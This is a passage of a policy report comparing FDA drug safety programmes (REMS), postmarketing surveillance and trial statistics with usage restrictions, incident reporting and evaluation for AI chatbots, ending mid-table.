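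Of the patients, 57% were concerned about privacy. To get some of the drugs, they had to let the manufacturer see their medical information, and several suspected that it would use this for marketing. About a third believed that the programmes existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor. Others wrongly thought that the company was monitoring their individual treatment and would step in if something went wrong.

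But many patients also found the programmes reassuring. When asked how a programme had affected their decision to take the drug, 86% said it either made no difference or made them more comfortable. One person chose natalizumab partly because of the close monitoring. A programme that makes patients less afraid of an effective drug can increase its use, a benefit that isn't included in a count of prevented injuries.

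Most of the doctors thought the programmes had little effect on their own practice, because they would have counselled and tested their patients anyway. Several complained about paperwork, particularly when a programme did not connect to their electronic records. One estimated the forms took 60 seconds, while another said a programme doubled the work for everyone. But some felt more comfortable prescribing with the extra oversight, and one said the monthly requirement for riociguat kept his team from becoming "a little slacker".

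Several of them expected the programmes to matter more for doctors who rarely treat the disease. A specialist may learn nothing from the training, but a community doctor who sees one or two such patients a year could easily forget a test. The paperwork can also discourage those doctors from prescribing the drug, so they send patients to a specialist instead. This may be safer for patients who can reach a specialist, but it makes treatment harder to get for those who can't.

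The interviews can't show how common any of these experiences are. Of the 31 doctors, 13 worked in Massachusetts and 28 at academic medical centres, so most had more expertise and support staff than a typical practice. More importantly, every patient in the study had taken one of the drugs or was in the care of someone who took part. The study missed the people the programmes disadvantaged most, who gave up during enrolment or whose doctors never offered the drug because of the forms.

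### Why the FDA ended two programmes in 2025

The FDA can loosen a REMS to reduce its burden, or end it once the drug no longer needs it. In 2016 it made vigabatrin's compulsory eye tests voluntary, and in 2025 it ended the programmes for clozapine and for CAR-T cell therapies.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. In rare cases it causes severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. Patients therefore have blood tests, weekly at first and later monthly. Under the REMS, doctors had to submit the results and pharmacies needed authorisation to dispense. Like iPLEDGE, the programme had problems when it changed systems in late 2021, and the FDA temporarily let pharmacists dispense without authorisation.

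In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the requirement to document blood counts was unnecessary for safe use. In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the programme, and it formally removed the programme in June. It acknowledged that the risk of neutropenia remained, but decided that warnings and testing advice on the label were enough to manage it and that ending the programme would make the drug easier to get. The label still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacies no longer have to withhold the drug from someone who misses one.

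In CAR-T cell therapy, a laboratory alters a patient's immune cells to attack a blood cancer, and doctors infuse them back into the patient. The cells can set off cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous inflammation throughout the body, or harm the nervous system. The REMS required hospitals to be certified, train their staff and have quick access to tocilizumab, a drug that treats the inflammation.

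The FDA relaxed this programme before ending it. In June 2024 it stopped requiring hospitals to report serious cases of either side effect to the programme (Buddha and Rodriguez-Chavez, *Evolving REMS for Complex Therapies*). Hospitals also no longer had to keep two doses of tocilizumab for each patient, as long as they could get one within two hours and another within eight. A year later the FDA removed the REMS, on the grounds that cancer specialists now had long experience of recognising and treating these reactions and that the label could convey the risks. It also shortened how long patients should stay near the hospital after treatment from four weeks to two. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers.

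In both cases the FDA reasoned that doctors could now manage the danger without compulsory checks. That judgement is about what will happen without the programme and doesn't require proof that the programme had failed. Buddha and Rodriguez-Chavez argue that clozapine's label still ensures safety, but they give no data on outcomes. No published study appears to have compared serious side effects before and after either programme ended.

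Many bosentan patients seem to have missed liver tests even when a programme required them, so there is some reason to expect that fewer clozapine patients will have their blood tests on time now that the clozapine programme has ended. How much harm this would cause depends on which tests they skip. Most cases of severe neutropenia occur in the first few months of treatment, so missing a test in the second month is far more dangerous than missing one in the tenth year. The central collection of blood counts ended with the programme, so researchers will have to use medical records and insurance claims to find out which tests patients are missing.

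## Detecting harm after release and testing whether a restriction worked

A drug trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Regulators therefore use postmarketing surveillance, collecting and analysing data on harms that appear in ordinary use after the drug goes on sale. An AI provider needs similar information to learn whether its system is hurting people and whether a restriction helped. Testing a restriction usually requires a comparison group and far more data than detecting the harm.

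### Spontaneous reports and health records

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) is a database of reports from people who suspect that a drug has harmed someone. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers must report the events they learn about. Manufacturers have 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, and can report some others quarterly or annually, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*.

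Reports like these cost little to collect and can reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. But many harms go unreported, and FAERS doesn't record how many people took the drug. Twenty reports of liver failure could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. The reporting rate also changes. If a news story raises the share of cases reported from 5% to 10%, 400 cases will produce 40 reports instead of 20, even though the drug is no more dangerous.

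Analysts partly get around the missing number of patients by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose FAERS held these:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 380 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 400) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5.

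Liver failure makes up 5% of the reports about this drug and 1% of the reports about the others, a ratio of 5. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. For example, doctors may prescribe the drug mostly to people whose livers are already failing. The ratio can also hide a real problem. If 600 patients also reported nausea, the drug would have 20 reports of liver failure out of 1,000, and the ratio would fall to 2 even though the number of liver failures hadn't changed.

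The FDA's Sentinel system uses active surveillance, which means searching health records instead of waiting for reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run analysis programs that the FDA sends them, and return summary results. The records show who received a drug and who later needed treatment, so the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare that rate with the rate among patients on a different drug. Sentinel misses harms that never reach a doctor, and a comparison can mislead if one drug's patients were sicker to begin with.

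### What the monitoring of chatbots can detect

Public databases of AI incidents resemble FAERS, with the added weakness that many of their entries originate from journalists' reporting. The 9,705 entries that Popchanovska and colleagues collected can show which kinds of harm recur, but not how often they happen per user. A reporting ratio would also be hard to interpret, because if journalists investigating companion apps mostly look for suicides, suicide will make up a large share of the entries about those apps.

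Providers have the missing number. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, uses aggregated data to track how often people on its individual plans use the service. Providers can also search conversations for signs of trouble. OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025:

| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users |
| --- | --- | --- |
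| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

Some users belong in more than one row. The first two rows describe users' condition, not harm that ChatGPT caused, since many of these users would have been in distress anyway.

OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. Suppose 1,500 users in a million talk about suicidal plans, and a detector finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the measured rate is 0.22%. If an update to the detector halves the mistakes, the measured rate falls to 0.17%. A provider that had introduced a time limit that month might report a 23% improvement, although just as many users talked about suicidal plans.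 OpenAI says its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones for this kind of reason.

The provider has more control over the quality of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic, depending on the kind of conversation. But applying those standards takes judgement, and clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

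Detecting a dangerous conversation protects the user only if somebody acts in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with reviewing disturbing messages. In October 2026, as OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a separate finding that a safeguard meant to warn parents had failed to do so.

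Even a provider with perfect detectors would lack the data on outcomes that Sentinel has. The provider's logs record who used the chatbot and what they wrote, but rarely who later went to hospital, lost a job or died. Hospitals have some of that information but don't know who was using a chatbot. Somebody would have to link the two sets of records, with users' consent or strong privacy protection. Short retention periods are another obstacle. Ansari notes that Google's cloud platform keeps logs of prompts and replies for 60 days for certain powerful models, which is long enough to investigate a cyberattack but too short to follow a dependence that develops over a year.

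### What companies must report in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

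The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for these models, but a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
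| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A separate duty covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type.

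The code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. If a man dies after months of delusional conversations and his family never looks at his phone, the company may never learn of a connection. A company that searches its logs carefully will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous.

Ansari argues in the September 2026 paper on governing models while they run that regulators could administer the reporting themselves, as they do with FAERS and its European equivalent, EudraVigilance, mainly because a provider may conceal or misdescribe what its system is doing and a provider-run reporting system doesn't protect against that. Ansari also points out that most drug reports concern minor events, so a regulator must be able to pick out the few severe ones quickly.

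Running the database would not be enough by itself. Manufacturers supply most of the reports in FAERS, so concealment remains possible there too. Its greater advantage is that patients and doctors can report directly to the FDA. A chatbot equivalent would need to accept reports from users, relatives and clinicians. Ansari also draws a lesson from aviation, that incident reporting should be separate from legal liability and independent bodies should investigate. A company facing lawsuits over suicides has a reason to write as little as possible about them. The argument against this separation is that families may need the reports to hold the company responsible.

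### Comparison groups and staggered rollouts

The simplest way to judge a restriction is to compare harm before and after it, but other things usually change in the same weeks. In this invented example, a provider caps session length for half its users, chosen at random, just as it repairs the model for everybody:

| Harmful events per 100,000 users | Month before | Month after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
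| Users with the cap | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Users without it | 40 | 30 | −10 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the cap would appear to have prevented 16 events. But events also fell by 10 among users without the cap, so the cap probably prevented only 6.

The table counts events per user because a cap increases the number of sessions. If 40 events occurred in 1,000 sessions before the cap and 40 occur in 2,000 shorter sessions afterwards, the rate per session has halved even though users are no safer.

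A provider that is unwilling to leave half its users without a protection for long can use a staggered rollout, in which everyone eventually gets the restriction but in a random order. For instance, a quarter of accounts could get it in the first month, another quarter in the second, and so on. Until the fourth month, some users remain without it for comparison, and a model update that reaches everyone at once affects both groups. This works well for harms that appear quickly, but if dependence takes six months to develop, the last group will have the restriction before any difference emerges.

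The order has to be random, or at least unrelated to risk. Character.AI did not meet this condition when it gave extra weeks to some of the teenagers who used it most.

A provider can sometimes test a restriction without an experiment by using an existing cut-off. If a limit applies only to minors, for example, the provider can compare users just under 18 with users who have just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. This comparison needs reliable birth dates, and the result may not hold for 13-year-olds.

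In all these designs, researchers should keep counting people who leave, or harm that moves to other services will look like a reduction in harm. Surveying a sample of both groups about their wellbeing and use of other services would reveal some of this displacement, though people who have left are less likely to answer.

### Measuring activity and measuring harm

FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024), a draft guide for drug manufacturers, lays out how a safety programme is supposed to lead from a problem to a health benefit. The same chain can describe a restriction on a chatbot:

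| Step | Example: a night-time curfew for minors |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | Teenagers lose sleep because they chat late at night |
| Inputs | Age estimation and software that enforces the curfew |
| Activities | The service closes to minors from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Outputs | The share of minors' accounts under the curfew |
| Outcome | Less late-night chatbot use, on any service |
| Impact | More sleep |

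Process measures cover the outputs and show whether the company is running the programme as planned. Outcome measures cover the last two rows. The curfew could apply to every minor's account without anyone sleeping longer, for example if teenagers switched to another app at 11 p.m.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers choose in advance one or a few measures for judging whether the programme is meeting its goal, much as a clinical trial has a main outcome, and that they set a target value. If a drug has had a programme since its approval, there is no earlier period to compare against, so the manufacturer has to estimate a baseline from clinical trials, published research or similar drugs.

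Most drug programmes have concentrated on process. Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, examined the assessment plans of 18 programmes that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018. All of them restricted how doctors, pharmacies or patients could use the drug. The plans contained 540 measures, and the researchers could classify 537:

| What the measure covered | Measures | Share |
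| --- | --- | --- |
| How the programme was running | 315 | 59% |
| Whether it reached patients, doctors and pharmacies | 112 | 21% |
| Knowledge and safe behaviour | 72 | 13% |
| Health outcomes | 30 | 6% |
| Whether the changes lasted | 8 | 1% |

One typical process measure was the date the programme's website went live. A manufacturer needs some measures like this to find out why a programme is failing. But Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato (2021) extended the analysis to 23 programmes in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* and found that only 12 of the plans included any evaluation of outcomes, so manufacturers could have reported complete success for the other 11 without counting injuries.

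European studies had a related weakness. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) found 19 completed studies of drug-safety measures in an official EU register. Of the 42 indicators these studies used, 21 were successful, one was partly successful, seven were inconclusive and 13 had too little information to judge.

Half may be too high an estimate of the success rate. Most of the studies had not set a threshold for success in advance, so Vora and colleagues often had to rely on the study's own conclusion. They also counted an indicator that missed its threshold as "inconclusive", which left no category for failure. Surveys, mostly of doctors, met 13 of 19 indicators, compared with eight of 23 for studies based on existing data such as medical records, although missing information partly explains the gap.

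### How many users a test needs

Process measures are popular partly because serious harms are rare. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a month, and a provider wants to know whether a restriction reduces it by 30%. With 15 million users in each group for one month, the provider would expect 150 events without the restriction and 105 with it.

Counts of rare events vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of their average. The gap of 45 events therefore has a standard deviation of √(150 + 105), or about 16, and is 2.8 standard deviations wide. To rule out chance at the usual 5% significance level, the provider has to observe a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations. If the 30% reduction is real, the expected gap is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, which is just enough to give the provider an 80% probability (the test's "power") of observing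 a gap that exceeds it.

In general, if r is the restricted group's rate divided by the unrestricted group's rate, the number of events needed in the unrestricted group is about

7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)².

| True reduction in harm | Events needed without the restriction | User-months per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47 | 4.7 million |
| 30% | 148 | 15 million |
| 10% | 1,491 | 149 million |

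A service with 100 million users could run the 30% test in a month using fewer than a third of its users. A companion app with a million users, split into two equal groups, would need two and a half years, and the app would probably have replaced its model several times by then.

Drug researchers can also have too few cases to tell whether a restriction worked. Shin and colleagues' study of isotretinoin had 29 pregnancies, but it would have needed about 71 across two equal groups to reliably detect a halving. The FDA says some drugs have too few patients to measure a programme's effect on health. It also warns that new prescribing information, insurers' decisions and press coverage can affect the result during the same period.

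An AI provider may need more than 15 million users. If it learns of only one harm in ten, it needs ten times as many users, assuming the restriction doesn't change the share of harms it learns about.

The required sample grows faster when a restriction affects few people. Suppose only 10% of users ever reach a session cap, and it cuts their risk by 30%. If the harm is spread evenly over all users, total harm falls by just 3%, and the provider would need about 1.7 billion user-months per group to detect that. The provider needs far less data if it compares only the people who reached the cap with people in the other group whose conversations were long enough to have reached it. It then needs 15 million user-months from such people in each group, or about 150 million user-months of ordinary traffic in each group. The provider has to record when the cap would first apply in both groups, because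 the cap changes what people do afterwards.

### Substitute measures

A provider can run a much smaller test if it measures something more common than the harm itself. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a one-week test with about 100,000 users in each group would be enough to detect a 30% fall.

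A fall in such a measure may not mean less harm. For example, doctors used to prescribe certain drugs after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who received one of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients who received a placebo.

Restrictions on chatbots can improve a measure of harm without reducing the harm itself. A session cap may make distress harder to detect, because the classifier has less conversation to analyse. If the classifier used to recognise suicidal intent around the tenth message and the cap now clears the conversation after five, flagged conversations will fall even if users are as suicidal as before. A time limit will reduce minutes of use almost by definition, but that doesn't show that anyone is less lonely. If a provider rewards its staff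 for reducing the number of flagged conversations, they may find it easier to flag fewer harmful conversations than to prevent them.

Tests with simulated users avoid some of these problems because researchers can give every model the same conversations. In August 2026, Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 AI model variants, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support from chatbots. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

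A test with simulated users gives good evidence about a model's replies, and a provider could use it to check whether a repaired model still needs a cap. But it can't show whether a restriction leads real people to open a rival app, whether they feel abandoned when a conversation ends, or whether a curfew gets them to bed earlier.

The safest substitute measures are the ones with the fewest steps between them and the harm. For a curfew, hours of sleep recorded by a phone or watch would be better than minutes on the chatbot, and both would be better than the number of parents who say they like the feature. A provider can also occasionally check a substitute against the real outcome. If several restrictions have reduced flagged conversations but none has reduced hospital visits in a large enough study, the provider should stop relying on flagged conversations.

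### When to tighten, keep or lift a restriction

The FDA's guide combines two questions: whether a programme met its own target, such as patients having their blood tests, and whether the health results are reassuring. Applied to a usage restriction, its reasoning looks like this:

| | Harm is low | Harm is still high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The restriction met its target | Keep it, or lift it if other protections are enough | It works as designed but doesn't prevent the harm, so redesign it |
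| The restriction missed its target | It may be unnecessary, or the provider may have chosen the wrong target | Reconsider the whole approach, including whether the system should stay available |

The lower left box is the easiest to misread. If few teenagers observe a curfew but they sleep well anyway, the provider may do better to drop the curfew than to enforce it more strictly.

A provider should respond to high harm by tightening a restriction only if there is evidence that a stricter version would affect the cause. A lower session cap, for example, won't help if most harmful replies come in the first few turns. The provider should also check whether harm has increased before it acts, since a rise in reports may come from publicity or a better detector.

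Before lifting a restriction, a provider needs some reason to think that the danger has gone or that something else now controls it. According to *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025), the FDA checked whether the gaps in care that had justified the clozapine programme in 1989 still existed. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be evidence that a repaired model performs safely in long conversations without the cap.

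Low harm while a restriction is in force may be due to the restriction, so it doesn't show that the restriction is unnecessary. The provider can test this by first lifting it for a small random group, but one month without cases is weak evidence that the harm has become rarer. If the harm still affected 1 in 100,000 users a month, a trial group of 100,000 would have no cases in 37% of months. When researchers observe no cases in n user-months, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A million user-months without a case would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3 in a million, which is less than a third of the original 1 in 100,000.

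Many tests will be inconclusive, so a provider should decide beforehand whether a restriction stays in that case. The choice can reasonably depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A break reminder that annoys people slightly could stay until there is evidence against it. A rule that shuts independent researchers out of a model, or removes an AI companion that adults value, should have an expiry date, so that the provider has to justify renewing it. Recording how many legitimate users hit each limit, and what they were trying to do, would give the provider some idea of that harm.

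Lifting a restriction in stages also gives a developer a second chance to test it. Microsoft raised Bing's cap in several steps, but did not mention in its posts keeping any group at the old limit. If it had kept a random tenth of users at six turns while the others moved to eight, it could have compared how often replies went wrong in the two groups and learned whether the extra turns were safe before raising the cap to thirty.

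## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Restrictions on AI are harder to run than restrictions on drugs in some ways and easier in others. A drug safety programme relies on doctors, pharmacies and a regulator to control a molecule that never changes. An AI provider usually has no equivalent of these controls, and its product usually does change. But unlike a drug company, it has a record of every use of its hosted product.

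### Who stands between the product and the user

A patient can't legally get isotretinoin unless a doctor prescribes it and a pharmacist dispenses it, and an insurer may refuse to pay. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA's review is too weak, and finds few equivalents in AI. Most people get a chatbot by opening an account, without a professional considering whether it suits them.

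Restrictions that need individual judgement are harder to apply to AI systems than to drugs. A doctor can decide that a drug is wrong for one patient, but a session cap applies equally to a novelist and someone in a manic episode. Access tiers allow more judgement, but the provider vets customers for its own product, whereas a drug's manufacturer is not usually the pharmacist who dispenses it.

Having no intermediary, such as a doctor, is an advantage when a rule needs no judgement. Many patients received fast-acting fentanyl against the rules, partly because their doctors disagreed with those rules. Software can end a session after 30 turns whether or not anyone agrees with the limit.

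### Whether the product stays the same

Researchers could combine twelve years of insurance claims to study liver testing in patients taking bosentan because the drug stayed the same throughout. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that combining data only makes sense if the products are comparable. AI products are harder to compare because developers keep releasing new models, and customers alter them by fine-tuning them or connecting them to other software.

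*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing drug-style approval, estimates that AI models often last 10 to 15 months. On a REMS schedule, the first assessment of a session cap would come after 18 months, by which time the provider would often have replaced the model.

Evidence about an AI system may stay valid for longer if the software around the model stays the same. Limbic, which makes an AI therapy service, tested its safety and clinical software with four language models. The models varied in quality on their own, but their scores converged when they ran inside Limbic's software, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). However, clinicians rated therapy technique in single sessions, and those ratings are of little use for predicting the effects of months of use.

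Because developers can change a model after release, evidence about an AI restriction goes out of date sooner than evidence about a drug restriction, but the AI restriction may also be needed for less time. Manufacturers could not change clozapine to stop it harming white blood cells, and its compulsory monitoring lasted from 1989 to 2025. Microsoft could fix Bing while its cap was in force, and raised the cap from 5 turns to 30 in under four months.

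### Whether harm rises with use

Limits on quantity assume that more use causes more harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators have extensive statistics on dangers such as liver damage, whereas nobody knows whether useful probabilities can be assigned to many of the harms from advanced AI. The evidence linking time spent with chatbots to loneliness is mostly correlational. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency's advisers also thought that the relationship between patients' engagement with an AI therapy device and their clinical outcomes might not be well understood.

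Drug programmes are a much stronger precedent for access tiers and monitoring than for session caps or time limits. None of the six kinds of ETASU (elements to assure safe use) limits quantity, because the label and the doctor determine the dose. iPLEDGE, the programme for isotretinoin, allows only a month's supply at a time, but that is to make patients return for a pregnancy test. Among limits on quantity, the case is strongest for request limits, because harms such as spam grow with the number of requests.

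### How much of actual use the supplier can see

Drug manufacturers learn about use indirectly and often late, as the fentanyl programme showed. Companies also leave promised research unfinished. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies and had submitted another eight for review.

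The provider of a hosted chatbot can count, the same day, how many sessions reached a cap. This is the clearest advantage AI has over drugs, but the count shows only whether the restriction is operating, not what happens to users afterwards.

Regulators see far less than providers do. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI, whose developers keep inconsistent documentation and hesitate to share it, with banking, where US government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. But Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

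### How easily users find a substitute

Restrictions on drugs and on AI can both fail because people turn to alternatives, but doing so takes much less effort with AI. A patient who is refused a drug has to find another doctor, another treatment or an illegal supplier, while a chatbot user can open a rival site within a minute.

The FDA can also put every maker of a drug under the same programme, as it did with fast-acting fentanyl, whereas one AI provider's cap binds only its own users. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect unreported development of advanced models because training them takes so much computing power. But detecting training would not stop someone from running an open-weight model that is already public. The case for restricting a use of AI is therefore much weaker when a rival product serves that use equally well.

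### Who can impose, review and lift a restriction

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), demand assessments of the REMS and end it. Drug companies have a reason to cooperate because they will need approval for their next products. But the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

No US agency has comparable authority over chatbots in general. California and New York require reminders, and the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026. But providers choose most usage restrictions themselves, and can impose them without measuring their effects or lift them without giving a reason.

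Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The news publication Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law as of 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Main backer or status | Distinctive feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
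| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. A regulator that can refuse a model could probably set conditions for approving it, much as the FDA does with a REMS. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better able to see whether a restriction worked in practice, but most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to start.

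A law that copied a REMS for AI would need more than a power to block models. It would also have to require companies to measure what each restriction achieves and make someone responsible for deciding when the restriction should end.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Most of the debate about drug-style regulation of AI concerns approval before release. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to veto the product. They don't reject it for AI, but they doubt the conditions it needs exist yet. Regulators would struggle to enforce testing and restrictions, and they lack established indicators of catastrophic risk. Tests also tend to cover only dangers that somebody has imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

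Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. A 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. This history suggests that usage restrictions could be a reasonable place to start. However, they acknowledge that society may not easily recover from the worst AI harms, so regulators may learn from them too late.

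The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models they are built on, because a regulator can test whether an application is safe and effective for a particular purpose. It also wants developers to demonstrate benefits. Such evidence matters for restrictions too, because a provider that doesn't know what people gain from long conversations can't tell whether a session cap deprives them of too much.

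Other papers are more favourable to the FDA's approach. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes applying the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Devices are arguably a better comparison than drugs, since many contain software that changes after approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for the most advanced models, but should take several preparatory steps first.

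*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, by contrast, argues against FDA-style approval for AI models. It responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then appeared to back away from the idea. The essay argues that regulators get blamed for harmful products but not for deaths caused by delay, and gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. It also argues that approval rules favour large companies and that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech may be unconstitutional.

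The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 months that many models last with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. This exaggerates the regulator's share of that time, because the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. A stronger objection is that AI is general-purpose. A drug has a short list of approved uses, whereas one AI model can help read medical scans and find software vulnerabilities, so a restriction aimed at one use can easily obstruct others.

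The argument about delay applies less well to restrictions after release, because a usage restriction, like a REMS, can make a product available that would otherwise be held back. Even the essay accepts that cybersecurity defenders could reasonably get powerful tools early, which amounts to an access tier.

### Chatbots that count as medical devices

A chatbot whose maker intends it to treat an illness is a medical device, so the FDA can already set conditions for it. REMS programmes apply to drugs, but the conditions for a device can be similar.

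In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The committee discussed limiting screen time, warning patients about overuse and requiring a full clinical evaluation before prescription. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members also wanted manufacturers to track overuse and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They thought selling the chatbot without a prescription would be much riskier, and they supported strict limits on use for patients aged 21 or under.

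Participants at the meeting also raised doubts about reminders. Brooke Trainum, an invited speaker, said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, who took part in the committee's discussion, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust machines, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems are allowed to do.

In 2026 the FDA began a pilot that puts some of these ideas into practice. The *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected manufacturers offer patients in a Medicare payment programme devices that the FDA has not authorised. Clinicians must supervise the treatment. The FDA asks manufacturers for performance goals, a data collection plan and interim reports at intervals such as every six months, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

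Limbic joined the pilot in August with Unpacked, an AI voice agent that provides scheduled 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone to Medicare patients with depression. It excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, among others. Clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment.

Unpacked restricts who receives the treatment and monitors each patient, much like a drug's elements to assure safe use (ETASU). But its clinicians work for Limbic's own care provider, so they are less independent than a pharmacist. The 20-minute sessions do not set a daily limit, because patients can also check in at any hour. Unpacked also excludes many high-risk patients, so good results would not show that it is safe for them.

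Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, interprets Limbic's selection as the FDA agreeing that Unpacked has enough clinical evidence to go on the market. But the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot. In Limbic's own trial, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or a model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave Limbic's version an average score of 4.5 for therapeutic skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models. The trial did not test whether anyone's depression improved.

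Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA's paper only asks for comments and changes no policy. Innolitics supports this approach because a study done before release tests only one version of a model. But it depends on companies doing the later work, and the unfinished drug studies suggest that many may not.

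None of this covers most people who talk to chatbots about their problems. A *Harvard Business Review* ranking, cited by the law firm Steptoe, put "therapy/companionship" first among uses of generative AI in 2025. People mostly use general chatbots or companion apps for this, and the November meeting excluded widely available general tools.

### A session cap written as a REMS

Suppose a provider finds that its companion chatbot gives more harmful replies after turn 40 of a conversation. It could set out a session cap in the way a manufacturer sets out a REMS:

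| Part of the plan | Entry for the session cap | Could a provider fill it in today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
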